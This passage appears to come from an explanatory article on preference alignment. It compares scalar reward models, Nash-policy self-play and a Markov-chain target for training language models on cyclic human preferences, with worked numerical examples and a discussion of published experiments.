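Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, each with one strong preference among three responses, in which the majority preferences form a cycle. When the types are almost equally common, the Nash policy writes each response about a third of the time. A tiny shift in the shares changes which response a scalar reward model scores highest, and training that fully maximises the reward would switch to that response. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy softens this contrast. If the three types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of people,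 the Bradley-Terry scores of the top and bottom responses differ by about 0.02. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training on those scores makes the top response only about 1.2 times as likely as the bottom one, if the reference policy wrote them equally often.

### A chain instead of a game

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, from June 2026, defines the target without a game. The model has a current response, x, and replaces it with a new response, y, with a probability proportional to

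(reference probability of y) × e^(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) measures how much people prefer y to x. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The target is the chain's stationary distribution, the share of time it spends on each response in the long run.

In the 70% cycle, with log-odds scores for U and an even reference policy, a chain at A moves to C 62% of the time, stays at A 27% of the time and moves to B 11% of the time. In the long run it spends a third of its time on each response, which matches the Nash policy's probabilities. The possible targets differ in the lopsided cycle. The three rows with a penalty or a chain use log-odds scores, an even reference policy and a penalty weight of 1.

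| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Single scores, with penalty | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Nash policy, with penalty | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |

The chain and the penalised game give similar results here, and the paper proves that they are nearly the same whenever the cyclic part of the scores is small. In that case, the first update of either method amounts to ordinary training on each response's average score. The second update adds most of the correction for cycles, so a developer may not need many rounds.

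The main difference is that the chain uses the previous response, while a Nash policy writes each response independently. A user who dislikes an answer could therefore ask the chain for one that people tend to prefer to it. The paper illustrates this with three annotators whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle. An annotator who keeps asking until their favourite answer appears needs three samples on average from the Nash policy, but two from a chain that always moves to the response most preferred to the current one. However, a policy that never repeated an answer would also need two, so the improvement doesn't require knowing the preferences.

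The paper objects that the Nash approach prepares for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a chatbot, since a user usually sees only one answer. The chain is difficult because the model must learn to sample a new response given the old one. The paper tests its theory only in a small simulation with 20 options and leaves implementation to future work.

### The case against a mixed target

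A mixed policy may answer the same question differently for no reason the user can see. This is harmless for poems about a goldfish, but in the wine stain example, an even mixture gives a third of users the answer that omits the warning about wool. Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more predictable also undoes the mixture, because the most probable response then displaces the others.

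Training also needs more comparisons than it would with a scalar model, which can score a single response. Swamy and colleagues point out that their method needs at least two samples to score any response. In their robotics experiments, they saved effort by comparing each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. This doesn't work for chatbots, because responses to different prompts can't be compared.

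The most serious objection to training towards the Nash policy is that the comparator's mistakes become part of the target. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. A judge ranks those two pairs correctly but wrongly prefers C to A, and the preferred response in each pair wins 70% of the time. The Nash policy then produces C, the worst response, a third of the time. Scalar scores fitted to the same verdicts would be equal, so they wouldn't identify A as the best either, but training on them would leave the reference policy unchanged.

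Without a penalty, small errors in the judge's scores can also change the target a lot. Say D beats A 51% of the time and beats B and C 60% of the time, while A, B and C form the 70% cycle. The Nash policy always writes D. If the judge scores D's win rate against A at 49% instead of 51%, the Nash policy writes D only 65% of the time, A 32% and C 3%. The penalty limits this sensitivity. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that, for both the chain and the penalised game, the target moves by at most a constant times the largest error in the scores, although the constant depends on how cyclic the scores are.

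### Whether cycles themselves bring a benefit

Experiments by Swamy and colleagues come closest to showing a benefit from cycles. They combined three groups of simulated raters, each with consistent preferences over three options, which made the overall preferences cyclic. SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly for a range of group sizes. Training with a continually updated reward model typically led to a policy that chose a single option.

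However, they built the cycles in and measured success as closeness to the Nash policy. The result shows that self-play can reach the Nash policy when cycles exist, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with what self-play produces.

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose a direction to move in, and each direction lost to those slightly further round the circle. Its policy kept sweeping round the circle during training, much as the policy in the table keeps moving between A, B and C, so it covered all directions only on average.

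In experiments unrelated to cycles, SPO matched or beat the reward model on control tasks with an ordinary reward. It did noticeably worse on some of these tasks when Swamy and colleagues flipped verdicts at random. They didn't test language models.

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD and self-play with standard RLHF on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat RLHF in 60% of comparisons, while pure self-play beat it in 49%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cycles, because Nash-MD learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model. Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend it to show that either approach was better. The training methods also formed a cycle, though its margins are so small that they may be chance. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat an averaged Nash policy, and that policy beat RLHF, each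 51% of the time.

A gain from Nash training need not come from cycles. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers, two of whom rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 and three in the order 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the Nash policy produces it. Response 1 wins more comparisons in total because everyone prefers it to response 2, so Bradley-Terry scores put it first. Nash training would therefore do better here by majority vote, even though the majority's preferences are transitive. The benchmark gains of preference models that can represent cycles may also come from something other than cycles.

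In a controlled test, a developer could train two language models by self-play in exactly the same way, one on a preference model's original scores and the other on those scores after using HodgeRank to subtract the cyclic part. People would then compare the two language models on prompts where repeated human votes had already shown a cycle without a Condorcet winner, and separately on prompts without such a cycle. If cycles matter, the model trained on the original scores should win mainly on the cyclic prompts.
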